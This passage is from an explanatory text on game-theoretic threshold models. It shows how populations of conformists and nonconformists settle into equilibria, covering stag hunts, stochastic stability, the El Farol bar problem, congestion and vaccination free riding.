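Sakhaei and colleagues found a proof that doesn't use the score. It covers any number of options and anyone who moves towards an option only after someone else has taken it up. The proof starts with one person who is content with her choice and adds the others one at a time. If a newcomer switches to A, the only change the people who were already content might want is to follow her to A. Each of them can do that only once, so after a limited number of turns they are all content again, and the next person can be added. If turns are random, a run of turns that settles everyone will come up sooner or later. This proof is more general, but it doesn't rule out that some carefully arranged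 order of turns would keep such a population switching for ever. For conformists with thresholds, the score rules that out.

### Who moves first

An equilibrium is guaranteed, but not a particular one. Consider two conformists, each with a threshold of one half, who look only at each other. Ann plays A and Beth plays B. If Ann gets the first turn, she sees that nobody else is playing A and switches to B. Both now play B, and neither wants to change. If Beth gets the first turn, she sees that everybody else is playing A and switches to A, and both play A from then on. The two women have the same thresholds and the same starting point in both cases. (If they revised at the same moment, they would swap strategies and then swap back, and Adam and colleagues show that simultaneous revision can produce two-step cycles like this one.)

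The score for Ann and Beth rises from −0.5 to 0 whichever of them moves, so it guarantees that they will settle but doesn't determine the outcome. The example also depends on each woman leaving herself out of the count. If they counted themselves, both would see a prevalence of exactly one half. Ties go to A, so Ann would stay, Beth would switch, and they would always end up on A.

Larger groups can have the same problem. Take ten people with the town's thresholds, four at 0.2 and six at 2/3, who again leave themselves out. The low-threshold people need to see two others playing A, and the high-threshold people need to see six. Suppose all four low-threshold people and two high-threshold people play A. Those two each see only five others playing A, so they want to leave. The other four high-threshold people see six, so they want to join. If one of those four moves first, all ten end up on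 A. If one of the two moves first, both eventually leave, and only the four low-threshold people stay on A. With turns in random order, the group has a two in three chance of ending up all on A and a one in three chance of staying split.

This kind of luck matters less in a large population, because one person's switch barely changes x. It is decisive only when the population starts close to a tipping point.

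### Stuck on the worse strategy

A population of conformists may settle at a bad equilibrium, as in the stag hunt. Thirty hunters may all keep hunting hares for 2 each, although they would earn 4 each by hunting stags together. Macy and Evtushenko describe a group that is even closer to the outcome its members want. Each member is keen enough to act once just one other person does, but none has a threshold of zero, so they will "wait in frustration for someone to throw the first rock". Everyone in Granovetter's first crowd rioted, although its members were far less keen on average.

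The objection is correct about the outcome. Nothing in the proofs of convergence suggests that the population settles somewhere good, and the score that drives the main one is not a measure of welfare. For the 30 stag hunters, it is 0 when everyone hunts hares and −145 when everyone hunts stags, though they earn twice as much with stags. (Rare mistakes can eventually shift a population from one equilibrium to another, though not always to the better one.)

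No hunter can get the payoff of 4 on her own. While the others hunt hares, she can choose only between 2 and 0, so the fact that hunters could double their payoff by switching together doesn't show that the prediction is wrong. The objection is stronger when people can talk and make binding agreements, which the model doesn't include, because an agreement among 20 of the 30 hunters would then be enough.

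An outsider can also pay people to switch to A. Sakhaei and colleagues show that if a population of conformists is at an equilibrium and some of them are offered a reward for playing A, nobody leaves A, and the population reaches the same new equilibrium regardless of the order in which people take turns. Their algorithm repeatedly selects the person whose reward would add the most A-players per unit of money spent. In their simulations, its total cost was close to the minimum possible.

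The cost depends on the spread of thresholds. With the 30 identical hunters, a sponsor who recruits them one at a time must offer the first a bonus of 2 and the tenth a bonus of 1.1. Once 20 are hunting stags, the others will join without a bonus. In Granovetter's second crowd, persuading one person with a threshold of 2 to join after seeing a single rioter would be enough to bring in the rest.

When people have different payoffs, they may not agree on which equilibrium is the bad one. In the town with two apps, the residents earn:

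| | Everyone uses B | Stable split | Everyone uses A |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 40% who like A better | 1 | 1.6 | 4 |
| The 60% who like B better | 2 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Average | 1.6 | 1.36 | 2.2 |

The split has the lowest average payoff, since neither group can reach the other. But moving everyone to B would hurt the people who like A, and moving everyone to A would slightly hurt the people who like B. If the payoffs are in money, the people who like A would gain enough from a move to A to compensate the others. Without compensation, the majority would have reason to oppose the move.

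## Which strategy lasts when people sometimes make mistakes?

Whether 30 stag hunters with a threshold of 2/3 all end up hunting stags (A) or hares (B) depends on how many of them hunt stags at the start, so you need to know something about the group's history to predict the outcome.

*Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) and *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) proposed a way to predict long-run behavior without knowing the population's history. In both, people nearly always choose a best response but occasionally do something else at random. This mistake could be a slip, an experiment, or the choice of a newcomer who doesn't know what everybody else does. If enough people make mistakes close together, the population passes its tipping point, and best responses then move it to the other equilibrium. So no equilibrium is permanent,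 and over a long enough period, the share of time the population spends at each one doesn't depend on where it started.

### Counting the mistakes

Suppose that all 30 hunters reconsider at once in every round, counting themselves in x. Each makes a mistake with probability ε (the Greek letter epsilon), independently of the others. If all of them are hunting hares, it takes 20 mistakes in one round to bring x up to 2/3. If all of them are hunting stags, 11 mistakes are enough, because only 19 stag hunters remain. When ε is small, the chance of 20 mistakes is roughly proportional to ε²⁰ and the chance of 11 to ε¹¹, so the group leaves stags far more often than it leaves hares:

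| Chance of a mistake | Average wait before leaving hares | Average wait before leaving stags |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26 million rounds | 39 rounds |
| 10% | 9 trillion rounds | 11,000 rounds |
| 5% | 6 billion billion rounds | 9 million rounds |

With a 10% chance of a mistake, most of the group hunts stags in only about one round in 800 million. That fraction falls towards zero as the chance of a mistake does. Game theorists call an equilibrium stochastically stable if the share of time the group spends in it does not shrink to zero in this limit. Here only the hare-hunting equilibrium is stochastically stable, although everybody would get twice the payoff from hunting stags.

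The number of mistakes needed depends only slightly on the details. Weidenholzer's (2010) survey, *Coordination Games and Local Interactions*, gives formulas for people who leave themselves out of x, and for the 30 hunters these come to 20 and 10. If people take turns, the numbers stay the same, but the mistakes have to accumulate faster than people correct them. Young's model looks quite different because it has separate groups, such as buyers and sellers, and each player responds to an incomplete sample of what others did in recent rounds. With two strategies, it still selects the same kind of equilibrium.

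### Risk dominance against payoff dominance

In a population of N identical conformists, it takes about τN mistakes to move the population from all B to all A, and about (1 − τ)N to move it back. So A lasts if τ is below one half, and B lasts if τ is above it. The strategy that lasts is therefore the risk-dominant one, which is the best response when half the others play each strategy. For the stag hunters, that is hunting hares.

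Hunting stags is the payoff-dominant choice, meaning everyone earns more when all hunt stags than when all hunt hares. The two criteria can agree. For 30 people with the messaging payoffs of 4, 0, 0 and 1, it takes six mistakes to move the group from the poor app to the good one and 25 to move it back, so the good app lasts.

When risk dominance and payoff dominance conflict, counting mistakes always selects the risk-dominant strategy, because the count depends only on the threshold. As long as τ stays at 2/3, the hunters end up hunting hares, whether their payoffs make stags or hares the better outcome. A sponsor could make stag hunting last instead by offering a bonus of more than 0.5 for it, but only for as long as the bonus continued.

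### How long is the long run?

The table also contains the most serious objection to the argument. Rarer mistakes and larger groups make the prediction sharper, but they also make the wait longer. With a 10% chance of a mistake, 30 stag hunters take about 11,000 rounds to switch away from hunting stags, and 60 take about 6 million. At one hunt a day, that is about 31 years for the smaller group and 17,000 years for the larger one.

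Sandholm (1998) concludes in *History Independent Prediction in Evolutionary Game Theory* that in populations of even moderate size, the sensible prediction is the convention people reached first. Weidenholzer notes that Mailath and colleagues had raised the problem themselves, using the example of the QWERTY keyboard. Many people consider its layout inefficient, but so many use it that independent mistakes by typists are very unlikely to replace it in any reasonable time. So for a large well-mixed population, the starting point still matters more than stochastic stability.

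Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, showed that the answer changes if people deal only with those near them. Suppose the 30 hunters stand in a circle and each hunts only with her two neighbours. With a threshold of 2/3, she hunts stags only if both neighbours do. Everybody is hunting stags until one hunter switches to hares by mistake. If she gets a turn before either neighbour, she switches back. If a neighbour goes first, which happens two times in three, the neighbour switches to hares as well. Two adjacent hare hunters never want to switch back, and hare hunting spreads from them around the whole circle.

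One mistake can therefore end stag hunting, however large the circle is. Returning to stag hunting takes at least 15 mistakes, spaced so that no two hare hunters remain side by side. The circle and the well-mixed group both favour hare hunting, but on the circle it can win within a realistic time.

*Coordination and local interaction* (1998) provides some experimental support for this. Its subjects repeatedly played a three-player coordination game. Those who interacted with their neighbours around a circle eventually settled on the risk-dominant equilibrium, while those in fixed groups quickly settled on the payoff-dominant one. A theory based on short-sighted best responses has difficulty explaining the second result. Perhaps people who know they will keep meeting the same two partners are willing to accept small losses at first to lead them to the better equilibrium.

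Local interaction doesn't always help a population reach full coordination faster. *Coordination problems on networks revisited* studies random networks of people with different thresholds. In many cases full coordination is stochastically stable, but a population with little randomness in its choices gets stuck before reaching it, at one of a huge number of equilibria in which only some people have adopted the better strategy.

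### When some mistakes are likelier than others

We can tell which equilibrium lasts by counting mistakes only if mistakes are about equally likely at each one. *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* (Bergin and Lipman, 1996) points out that this assumption is hard to reconcile with the usual explanation that people are experimenting. Hunters who all earn 4 have much less reason to try something else than hunters stuck on 2.

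Suppose the chance of a mistake is 10% when the group is hunting hares and 1% when it is hunting stags. The average wait before leaving stags rises to about 200 trillion rounds, compared with 9 trillion for leaving hares, so the group now spends 96% of its time on stags. If the chance of a mistake on stags were 5% instead, the average wait before leaving stags would be only 9 million rounds, and the group would still spend nearly all its time on hares.

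If the chance of a mistake is ε on hares and ε to the power α on stags, the group leaves hares with a probability of order ε²⁰ and leaves stags with a probability of order ε to the power 11α. Stags last if 11α is greater than 20, which means α is above about 1.8. In a very large group, the boundary for α is τ/(1 − τ), which is 2 for these hunters. Bergin and Lipman's example has a threshold of 3/5, which gives a boundary of 3/2.

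Bergin and Lipman also proved a more damaging general theorem. For any equilibrium at which a population could stay forever if nobody made mistakes, there are error rates that make the population spend almost all its time there. These rates can be as small as one likes, but they differ between states of the population. We therefore can't predict which equilibrium lasts just by assuming that mistakes are rare; the prediction depends on how the error rates compare. The original result still holds if the rates stay in fixed proportion as they shrink, for instance if mistakes on hares are always three times as common as mistakes on stags. Bergin and Lipman wanted economists to explain why people make mistakes before drawing conclusions from them, but did not argue that every pattern of errors is plausible.

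People plausibly take more care to avoid mistakes that would lose them more. For the stag hunters, this strengthens the case that hunting hares will last. Someone who tries stags while everybody else hunts hares loses 2, while someone who tries hares while everybody else hunts stags loses only 1. The loss shrinks with each further mistake, because the earlier ones have brought x closer to the threshold. If the hunters take turns, the 20 mistakes that lead from hares to stags lose them 2, 1.9, 1.8 and so on down to 0.1, or 21 in total. The 11 that lead back lose them 1, 0.9, 0.8 and so on down to 0, or 5.5 in total. If the chance of a mistake is ε raised to the power of the loss, the move from hares to stags has a probability of order ε²¹, and the move back has one of order ε⁵·⁵.

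In large populations these totals are proportional to τ² and (1 − τ)², so the risk-dominant strategy still lasts, and by a wider margin than before. This result depends on everyone having the same payoffs. Ille, in *The Dynamics of Norms and Conventions under Random Matching*, finds that when errors depend on losses, Young's prediction still holds if the payoffs have a certain symmetry or if only relative losses matter, but not in general.

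So the long-run prediction for the stag hunt depends on psychology. If contented people rarely experiment, stags may last, and if people mainly avoid costly mistakes, hares will. (Later sections cover experiments that measured error rates.)

The prediction for the circle is much less sensitive to this. One mistake can end stag hunting, but it takes at least 15 to end hare hunting, so α would have to exceed 15 to reverse the prediction. That number grows with the size of the circle.

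Weidenholzer describes Kim and Wong's discovery of another weakness in the well-mixed model. Adding an option that nobody should ever choose can reverse the model's prediction. Suppose a hunter could also poison the hares, though this would leave her much worse off whatever the others do. If a single poisoner is enough to make hares worthless to everyone, one mistake moves the whole group to stags, while moving it back still takes several. A model with two strategies leaves such options out, and it may be hard to know whether including them would change the prediction.

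### Two groups with opposite favourites

When people have different payoffs, risk dominance no longer determines which strategy lasts, because a strategy can be risk-dominant for some people and not for others. In the town with two messaging apps, A is risk-dominant for the residents who prefer it (τ = 0.2), and B is risk-dominant for the rest (τ = 2/3).

Neary (2012), in *Competing conventions*, calls this kind of problem the Language Game. Everybody deals with everybody else and must use one strategy for all of them. In a town of 30, the numbers of mistakes needed to move between all B, all A and the split, in which each group uses its favourite, are:

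| Who lives in the town | From all B to the split, and back | From the split to all A, and back | What lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 like A better, 18 like B better | 6, 7 | 8, 11 | Everyone uses A |
| 8 like A better, 22 like B better | 6, 3 | 12, 11 | Everyone uses B |
| 15 like A better, 15 like B much better (τ = 0.8) | 6, 10 | 9, 7 | The split |

In the first town, each step towards A takes fewer mistakes than the step back. A lasts even though 60% of residents would rather have B, because the people who like A care more about the difference. They get four times as much from their favourite app as from the other, while B's supporters get only twice as much. In the second town, B's supporters have the same preferences, but there are enough of them for B to last.

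In the third town, both groups have strong preferences and neither is larger, so they never share an app. Everybody earns 2 on average, because half of each person's contacts use the other app. If they all used A, the average would be 2.5, but B's supporters would get only 1 each. The split lasts because everyone is choosing a best response and because it takes more mistakes to end it than to create it.

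Neary finds that the outcome depends on each group's size, the strength of its preferences, and how quickly it adapts, none of which has an effect when everyone is alike. Becoming relatively larger or quicker to adapt never hurts a group.

The split also depends on each person having to use the same app with everybody. *Competing Conventions with Costly Acquisition of Information* lets people pay to learn which group the other person belongs to before choosing an app. If the cost is low enough, everybody coordinates. People use their own favourite within their group, and the two groups communicate using the favourite of the group with the stronger preferences or the larger numbers. In the first town that app would be A, but only narrowly, since it takes four mistakes to switch messages between the groups from B to A and five to switch them back. B's supporters would do better than if everyone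 always used A, because they could still use B among themselves.

### When some people know more than others

Differences in information can also allow two strategies to persist. *The coexistence of conventions* (1995) places people in a "social space" where the game varies with location and each player knows only roughly where she is. If the space is uneven in certain ways, each strategy can survive in its own region.

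*Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination* (Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber, 2025) studies a model with no separate regions, in which everybody can have the same payoffs. Each person plays the best response to a random sample of other people's choices, without knowing x. If everybody's sample is the same size, and larger than one, no mixture of A and B is stable. For example, suppose every hunter asks two others what they are hunting, and hunts stags only if both do. She therefore hunts stags with probability x². Since x² is less than x when x is between 0 and 1, stag hunting dies out unless everybody starts with it.

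Suppose that 400 of 900 hunters know x exactly, the other 500 ask two people, and 80% of all 900 are hunting stags. The 400 well-informed hunters all prefer stags, because 80% is above their threshold of 2/3. Of the other 500, 64% happen to ask two stag hunters, so 320 hunt stags as well. The total is 720 out of 900, which is 80% again.

This mixture is stable. When x is at least 2/3, the share who would choose stags is 4/9 + (5/9)x². Its slope at 80% is 0.89, which is below 1, so small disturbances fade, as they do at a stable crossing of F(x) with the diagonal. At 100% the slope is 1.11, so if everyone hunted stags and a few people switched to hares, the share hunting stags would fall to 80%. If x falls below 2/3, the well-informed hunters switch to hares too, and stag hunting collapses.

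At 80%, nearly a third of pairs consist of one stag hunter and one hare hunter. The 180 people hunting hares earn 2.8 on average but could earn 3.2 by hunting stags, so this is not an equilibrium in the usual sense. It lasts only while people keep relying on small samples. Arigapudi and colleagues suggest they might do so because new people may keep arriving, like first-time buyers in a housing market full of experienced investors, and because people tend to trust small samples more than they should. Even when a mixture is stable, a population may not reach it from every starting point. In this model, mixtures that can be reached from nearly all starting points occur only under fairly narrow conditions, which include two sides with different favourites and enough people who look at just one other person.

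## Where does a population of nonconformists settle?

A large population of nonconformists has only one equilibrium, which it reaches from every starting point. When a nonconformist takes up A, the others have a reason to avoid it, so leads shrink. Among conformists, small leads can grow because each person who takes up A gives the others more reason to do the same, and the population may therefore have several equilibria.

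F(x) is still the share of people who would choose A at prevalence x, but these are now the people whose thresholds are at or above x. As x rises, this share falls or stays level while the diagonal rises, so the curve and the diagonal cross once. A spreads when x is below the crossing and declines when x is above it.

There is at most one equilibrium even if the curve has jumps. Suppose there were two, one with 40% of people playing A and one with 60%. Everyone who plays A in the 60% equilibrium has a threshold of at least 0.6, so they would all prefer A when only 40% play it. But then at least 60% of people would play A in the 40% equilibrium, which is impossible. The same argument rules out any other pair of equilibria.

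### Three kinds of free rider

Suppose everybody in the flu-shot example is a free rider, who books an appointment (A) only while few enough others have one. Of the town's residents, 30% are eager, with a threshold of 0.8, 40% are middling, with a threshold of 0.5, and 30% are reluctant, with a threshold of 0.2.

| Share with a booking | Share wanting one | What happens to bookings |
|---|---|---|
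| 20% or less | 100% | Rise |
| Above 20%, below 50% | 70% | Rise |
| Above 50%, up to 80% | 30% | Fall |
| Above 80% | 0% | Fall |

Bookings settle at 50%. All the eager residents book, none of the reluctant ones do, and half of the middling ones supply the remaining 20 percentage points.

The middling residents all have the same threshold, but they can't all settle on the same choice. If they all booked, 70% of the town would have bookings, and the middling residents would all want to cancel. If none of them booked, only 30% would have bookings, and they would all want one. When 50% of the town has bookings, each of them is indifferent, so nobody gains by switching. Which of them end up with bookings depends on the order in which they got their reminders.

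At 50% prevalence, one extra booking makes the middling residents want to cancel, and one extra cancellation makes them want to book, so prevalence returns to 50%. The conformists in the town with two messaging apps were also indifferent at their tipping point, but there one extra user was enough to set off further switching. Aghaeeyan and Ramazi represent indifference by letting a group split in any proportion when x is exactly at its threshold, so their results for large populations don't depend on how people break ties.

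Prevalence can settle before individuals do. If nobody has a booking at first, the share with one reaches 50% after people have had about 1.1 reminders each on average. At that point the bookings are still in the wrong hands:

| Residents | Share of the town, booked when x first reaches 50% | Share of the town, booked in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Eager | 20.4% | 30% |
| Middling | 27.2% | 20% |
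| Reluctant | 2.4% | 0% |

Some reluctant residents booked in the first days, when few others had, and some eager ones have not yet received a reminder. As the reluctant ones cancel and the eager ones book, middling residents cancel just fast enough to keep the total at 50%.

### The general formula

For any number of groups, put them in order from the highest threshold to the lowest. Let τₖ be the threshold of group k, ρₖ its share of the population, and ηₖ the combined share of the first k groups. The benchmark group is the last one whose threshold is above the combined share of the groups before it, so that τₖ > ηₖ₋₁. In Aghaeeyan and Ramazi's solution, every group before the benchmark plays A, every group after it plays B, and the benchmark group contributes A-players amounting to

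min{τₖ − ηₖ₋₁, ρₖ}

of the population. In the town, the middling residents are the benchmark, and they contribute min{0.5 − 0.3, 0.4} = 0.2.

If the benchmark group is too small to bring x up to the group's threshold, every member plays A and nobody is indifferent. For instance, if the middling residents had a threshold of 0.75, they would all book, and bookings would settle at 70%.

Put another way, the equilibrium is the largest x for which at least a share x of the population has thresholds of x or more. (The h-index, which some universities use to rank researchers, has the same form. It is the largest number h such that h of a researcher's papers have at least h citations each.)

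The formula implies that a campaign can make some residents more eager without raising bookings. Suppose a campaign turns a third of the reluctant residents, or a tenth of the town, into eager ones. Eager residents now make up 40% of the town, but bookings still settle at 50%, because the share of the town made up of middling residents who book falls from 20% to 10%. Among conformists, a committed group of about a tenth of the population could sometimes bring in everybody else. To raise bookings here, the campaign would have to raise the middling residents' threshold. A threshold of 0.6 would bring bookings to 60%.

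### Small groups and counting oneself

In a small group, people with the same threshold can settle on different strategies without being indifferent. Suppose the town has ten residents, three eager, four middling and three reluctant, and each looks at the other nine. If three eager and two middling residents have bookings, each of those two middling residents sees four others with bookings, or 44%, and keeps hers. The other two middling residents see five, or 56%, and stay out. All four strictly prefer what they are doing, because those with bookings see one fewer booking among the others than those without.

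If the residents count themselves, that difference disappears. With five bookings, everybody sees 50%, and ties go to A, so the next middling resident without a booking makes one. With six, everybody sees 60%, so the next middling resident with a booking cancels it. The total then alternates between five and six forever. A middling threshold of 0.55 would have the same effect, so the alternation does not depend on the rule for ties.

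Ramazi and Cao (2018), in *Asynchronous Decision-Making Dynamics Under Best-Response Update Rule in Finite Heterogeneous Populations*, proved that when people revise one at a time, the number of cooperators eventually either stays fixed or fluctuates by at most one. The people in their model choose whether to cooperate or defect, and each has her own payoffs from either a prisoner's dilemma or a snowdrift game (another name for hawk-dove). From any starting point, the population reaches a time after which everyone more cooperative than some benchmark type always cooperates and everyone less cooperative always defects. The fluctuation that can remain is the flipping that Ramazi and Roohi attribute to self-counting.

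When people leave themselves out, the score that showed why conformists stop switching also works for nonconformists, with its sign reversed. Let T be the largest number of other A-players a person will tolerate, and score each state as the sum of the A-players' values of T minus the number of pairs of A-players. As before, no switch can lower the score, so the switching must stop. (This depends on people taking turns. If they all revised at once, they could all rush to the same strategy and back again, as a later section explains.)

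### The bar that never settles

In the best-known problem about avoiding a crowd, people must choose before they can see the crowd. Arthur (1994), in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, imagined 100 people who decide each week whether to go to El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 people come. Their only information is the attendance in past weeks.

A person goes if she expects fewer than 60 people and stays at home if she expects more. This is the nonconformist rule with a threshold of about 0.6, applied to a forecast instead of the current x. A forecast that everyone shares will be wrong, because all 100 people go if they expect fewer than 60, and nobody goes if they expect more.

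Arthur simulated the problem by giving each person a few random forecasting rules, such as "the same as last week", "the average of the last four weeks" or simply "67". Each week, people acted on whichever of their rules had been the most accurate so far. Average attendance converged to 60. On average, 40% of the rules in use predicted more than 60 people and 60% predicted fewer. If 70% predicted more than 60 for a long time, only about 30 people would come, and people would switch to rules that predicted about 30. People kept changing rules throughout the simulation, so the crowd never became a fixed group.

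So the average ends up near the threshold, as it does in a population of identical nonconformists who can see x. People with the same tastes also end up doing different things. But attendance in Arthur's simulation doesn't settle. *The Interplay Between Analytics and Computation in the Study of Congestion Externalities* (Zambrano, 2004) reports a run of 10,000 weeks in which mean attendance was 59.07, with a standard deviation of 12.8. Attendance crossed its median 7,901 times, compared with about 5,000 for weeks in random order, so a busy week tended to be followed by a quiet one.

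Zambrano explains the average by treating the problem as a game in which people try to predict attendance. No set of definite predictions is an equilibrium of this game, so people randomise in every equilibrium. Median attendance is then 60, and mean attendance is between 59 and 61. Zambrano argues that the long-run pattern of attendance approaches that of these equilibria, even though the people in Arthur's model don't randomise. This explains the average better than it explains the size of the swings. If 100 people randomised independently and about 60 came on average, the standard deviation of attendance could be at most about 4.9, well under half of that in the simulation. Zambrano also describes an experiment by Leady in which average attendance among human players was about 60%, although their play didn't approach any equilibrium.

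The people in Arthur's bar problem would settle if they decided one at a time and could see who else was going. If each went whenever fewer than 60 others were going, attendance would stop at exactly 60, because each person at the bar would see 59 others there and each person at home would see 60. In the prediction game, people ignore their own effect on attendance, so everyone with an accurate forecast makes the same choice, and a lasting split is impossible. The same self-counting problem can cause much larger fluctuations when everybody decides at once.

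The minority game simplifies El Farol further. In Challet and Zhang's *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game*, an odd number of players choose between two sides, and everyone on the less crowded side gets a point. The players are nonconformists with a threshold of one half, but they know only which side won in the last few rounds. Each player draws several random strategies, which specify a choice for every possible recent history, and uses the one that would have won most often so far.

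With 1,001 players, the number on each side fluctuated around half. The swings were smaller when players remembered ten rounds than when they remembered six. Players generally did worse when they had more strategies to choose from, apparently because they switched too often. Zambrano reports that Marsili, Challet and Zecchina later found that play converges to the game's equilibria if players allow for their own effect on the outcome, but not if they ignore it.

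### Settled but inefficient

In the minority game, an even split is also the best outcome, because 500 of the 1,001 players win. The players do worse than this only because the split fluctuates. When the two options aren't equally good, nonconformists can lose a lot by settling at the wrong split.

Take the motorway (A) and the back road from earlier, with payoffs of 4(1 − x) and x. If all drivers are alike, they settle at x = 0.8, where either road earns them 0.8. The average payoff across all drivers is 5x(1 − x), which is highest when only half of them use the motorway:

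| Share on the motorway | Motorway driver | Back-road driver | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (equilibrium) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 2 | 0.5 | 1.25 |

Each driver who joins the motorway slows down everyone already on it, but ignores that delay when choosing a road. An even split wouldn't benefit everyone, though, because drivers on the back road would get 0.5 instead of 0.8. Schelling points out that in such cases people need to take turns, draw lots or pay compensation for everyone to gain. A motorway toll of 1.5, with the proceeds shared equally, would make everyone better off. Drivers would be indifferent between the roads when half of them took the motorway, and each would end up with 1.25.

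Better information can even make the outcome worse. In another of Schelling's examples, drivers in an emergency choose between two unfamiliar routes and split about evenly because they don't know which is better. A traffic helicopter that reports which route is less congested moves them towards the equilibrium, where both routes are equally bad. On the two roads above, its reports would cut the average payoff from 1.25 to 0.8.

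Free riding on vaccination leads too few people to choose A, rather than too many. Suppose people who get a flu shot each lose 3 in time and discomfort, and people who go without lose 10(1 − x) on average to illness. Coverage settles at 70%, where both groups lose 3. At 85%, vaccinated people would still lose 3 but unvaccinated people would lose only 1.5, so some would gain and nobody would be worse off. The average loss is lowest at 85%, where it is about 2.8. At 100%, everybody would lose 3, as at the equilibrium. Schelling found the same pattern in motorists carrying tow cables, where the equilibrium is as good as everyone carrying one. The vaccination average leaves out people who can't have the shot, though, and they would gain from every extra person who did.

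## Where does a large mixed population settle?

In a population of conformists and nonconformists, each new A-player attracts some people to A and deters others. Such a population can have several stable equilibria, as a population of only conformists can. In some of these equilibria, a group of indifferent nonconformists keeps the prevalence of A steady, as the middling residents do in the flu-shot town.

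F(x) now counts the conformists with thresholds at or below x and the nonconformists with thresholds at or above x. As x increases, F jumps up at each conformist threshold and drops at each nonconformist one.

Aghaeeyan and Ramazi use F to work out how fast prevalence changes. Each turn changes x by (F(x) − x)/N on average, as in the town with two messaging apps. Let one unit of time be N turns, so that each person gets one turn per unit on average. Then x changes at an average rate of

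dx/dt = F(x) − x.

In a large population the luck of the draw nearly cancels out, and x follows this equation closely. (Small mixed populations can keep fluctuating, which the next section covers.)

### One population with three equilibria

Aghaeeyan and Ramazi's example has one group of nonconformists and two groups of conformists, who can be called early and late:

- Nonconformists, 60% of the population, with a threshold of 0.85.
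- Early conformists, 10%, with a threshold of 0.35.
- Late conformists, 30%, with a threshold of 0.75.

| Prevalence of A | Who prefers A | F(x) | What happens to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 35% | Nonconformists | 60% | Rises |
| Above 35%, below 75% | Nonconformists and early conformists | 70% | Moves towards 70% |
| Above 75%, below 85% | Everybody | 100% | Rises |
| Above 85% | All conformists | 40% | Falls |

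Prevalence can rest at 70%, 75% or 85%:

| Prevalence | Nonconformists | Early conformists | Late conformists | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | All play A | All play A | All play B | Yes |
| 75% | All play A | All play A | One in six plays A | No |
| 85% | Three in four play A | All play A | All play A | Yes |

(One line of the printed equations has the early conformists leaving A when x is above 0.75. It should say when x is below 0.35, as the rest of the example assumes.)

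If nobody plays A at first, only the nonconformists want to. Prevalence rises toward 60% and reaches 35% after an average of about 0.9 turns per person. The early conformists then start to join, so prevalence rises toward 70% instead. It slows as it gets closer, reaching 69% about 4.4 turns per person from the start.

If everybody plays A at first, its prevalence falls to 85% after 0.3 turns per player and stops abruptly, because all the nonconformists want to leave A just above 85% and return to it just below. Aghaeeyan and Ramazi note that, in general, prevalence reaches an equilibrium in a finite time if a nonconformist group is split there, but only gradually approaches one where every group is unanimous.

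### The conditions for each equilibrium

Between thresholds, F is flat. It can therefore meet the diagonal on a flat stretch, where it drops, or where it jumps up. Each of these gives a different kind of equilibrium:

| At the equilibrium | What F does there | Stable? |
|---|---|---|
| Every group is unanimous | Stays flat | Yes |
| One nonconformist group is split | Drops | Yes |
| One conformist group is split | Jumps up | No |

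For every group to be unanimous, the combined population share of the groups playing A must be a prevalence at which they all prefer A and everyone else prefers B. That share must be above the thresholds of the conformists who play A and the nonconformists who play B, and below the thresholds of the conformists who play B and the nonconformists who play A. In the example, the nonconformists and early conformists play A, and their combined share is 0.7, which is above 0.35 and below both 0.75 and 0.85.

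For a group to be split, x must equal its threshold τ. Let ρ be the group's share of the population, and S the share made up by people outside the group who prefer A when x = τ. The condition is

S < τ < S + ρ,

and the group supplies the missing τ − S. Without the group, there would be too few A-players to reach its threshold, and with all of it there would be too many. The condition is the same for conformists and nonconformists. For the late conformists, S is 0.7 and S + ρ is 1, so they can be split at 0.75, with 5% of the population coming from their group. For the nonconformists, S is 0.4 and S + ρ is again 1, so they can be split at 0.85. The early conformists can't be split, because the nonconformists alone make S equal to 0.6, well above 0.35.

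As in the earlier examples, when a conformist group is split between A and B, one extra A-player leads more of its members to switch to A, while in a split nonconformist group, one extra A-player leads someone to switch from A to B. When every group is unanimous, x isn't at anyone's threshold, so one extra A-player changes nobody's preference, and she switches back to B when she gets a turn.

Stable equilibria and tipping points alternate, as they do among conformists. F(x) − x is negative just above a stable equilibrium and positive just below the next stable equilibrium. The difference falls as x rises between thresholds, and it jumps down at nonconformist thresholds. So it can turn positive only by jumping up at a conformist threshold, and the jump that takes it past zero is a tipping point. The lowest and highest equilibria are always stable. If a population has only one equilibrium,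 it reaches that equilibrium from every starting point.

Tipping points again separate the starting points that lead to different stable equilibria. In the example, any start below 75% leads to 70%, and any start above 75% leads to 85%. From exactly 75%, prevalence may stay there, rise or fall. Who plays A at the start makes no difference. If 74% of the population starts out playing A, prevalence falls to 70% even if that 74% includes every late conformist.

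These conditions exclude coincidences, such as a conformist group and a nonconformist group having the same threshold. This happened in the first section's group of ten, where all six conformists and all four nonconformists had a threshold of 0.5. In a large population with the same proportions, F is 40% when x is below one half and 60% when x is above it. Prevalence settles at 40% or 60%, as it did for the ten people, and the tipping point is one half. If 60% were nonconformists instead, F would be 60% below one half and 40% above it, and prevalence would settle at one half from any start. Everybody is indifferent there, so the half that plays A can be any mixture of the two types.

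Vanelli and colleagues apply the same reasoning to thresholds that vary smoothly. Suppose a share α of the population are conformists, and the thresholds of both types are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Then

F(x) = αx + (1 − α)(1 − x).

With conformists alone, every prevalence is an equilibrium, as before. With any nonconformists, the only equilibrium is one half, but the population approaches it slowly if they are few. If 1% are nonconformists, prevalence takes about 35 turns per person to cover half the remaining distance to equilibrium, compared with 0.7 turns per person if 50% are.

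### How nonconformists start a change

Suppose the nonconformists leave the 60/30/10 population. Early conformists then make up 25% of those who remain, and late conformists 75%. If nobody plays A, nobody wants to, so its prevalence stays at zero. Even if 74% started with A, it would die out, because only the early conformists would want to keep playing it, and they are too few to keep x above 35%. *Awareness in collective decision-making* (2026) makes the same point about conformists on a network. If they all start with the old strategy, they never leave it without outside intervention, and the usual remedy is a committed minority that plays the new one.

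With the nonconformists present, a population that starts at zero reaches 70%. That figure overstates their influence, because most of the 70% are the nonconformists themselves. It is more informative to ask how many conformists they bring with them. Here is the answer for different numbers of nonconformists, with one early conformist for every three late ones throughout:

| Nonconformists in the population | Final prevalence, starting from zero | Conformists who end up playing A |
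|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | None |
| 30% | 30% | None |
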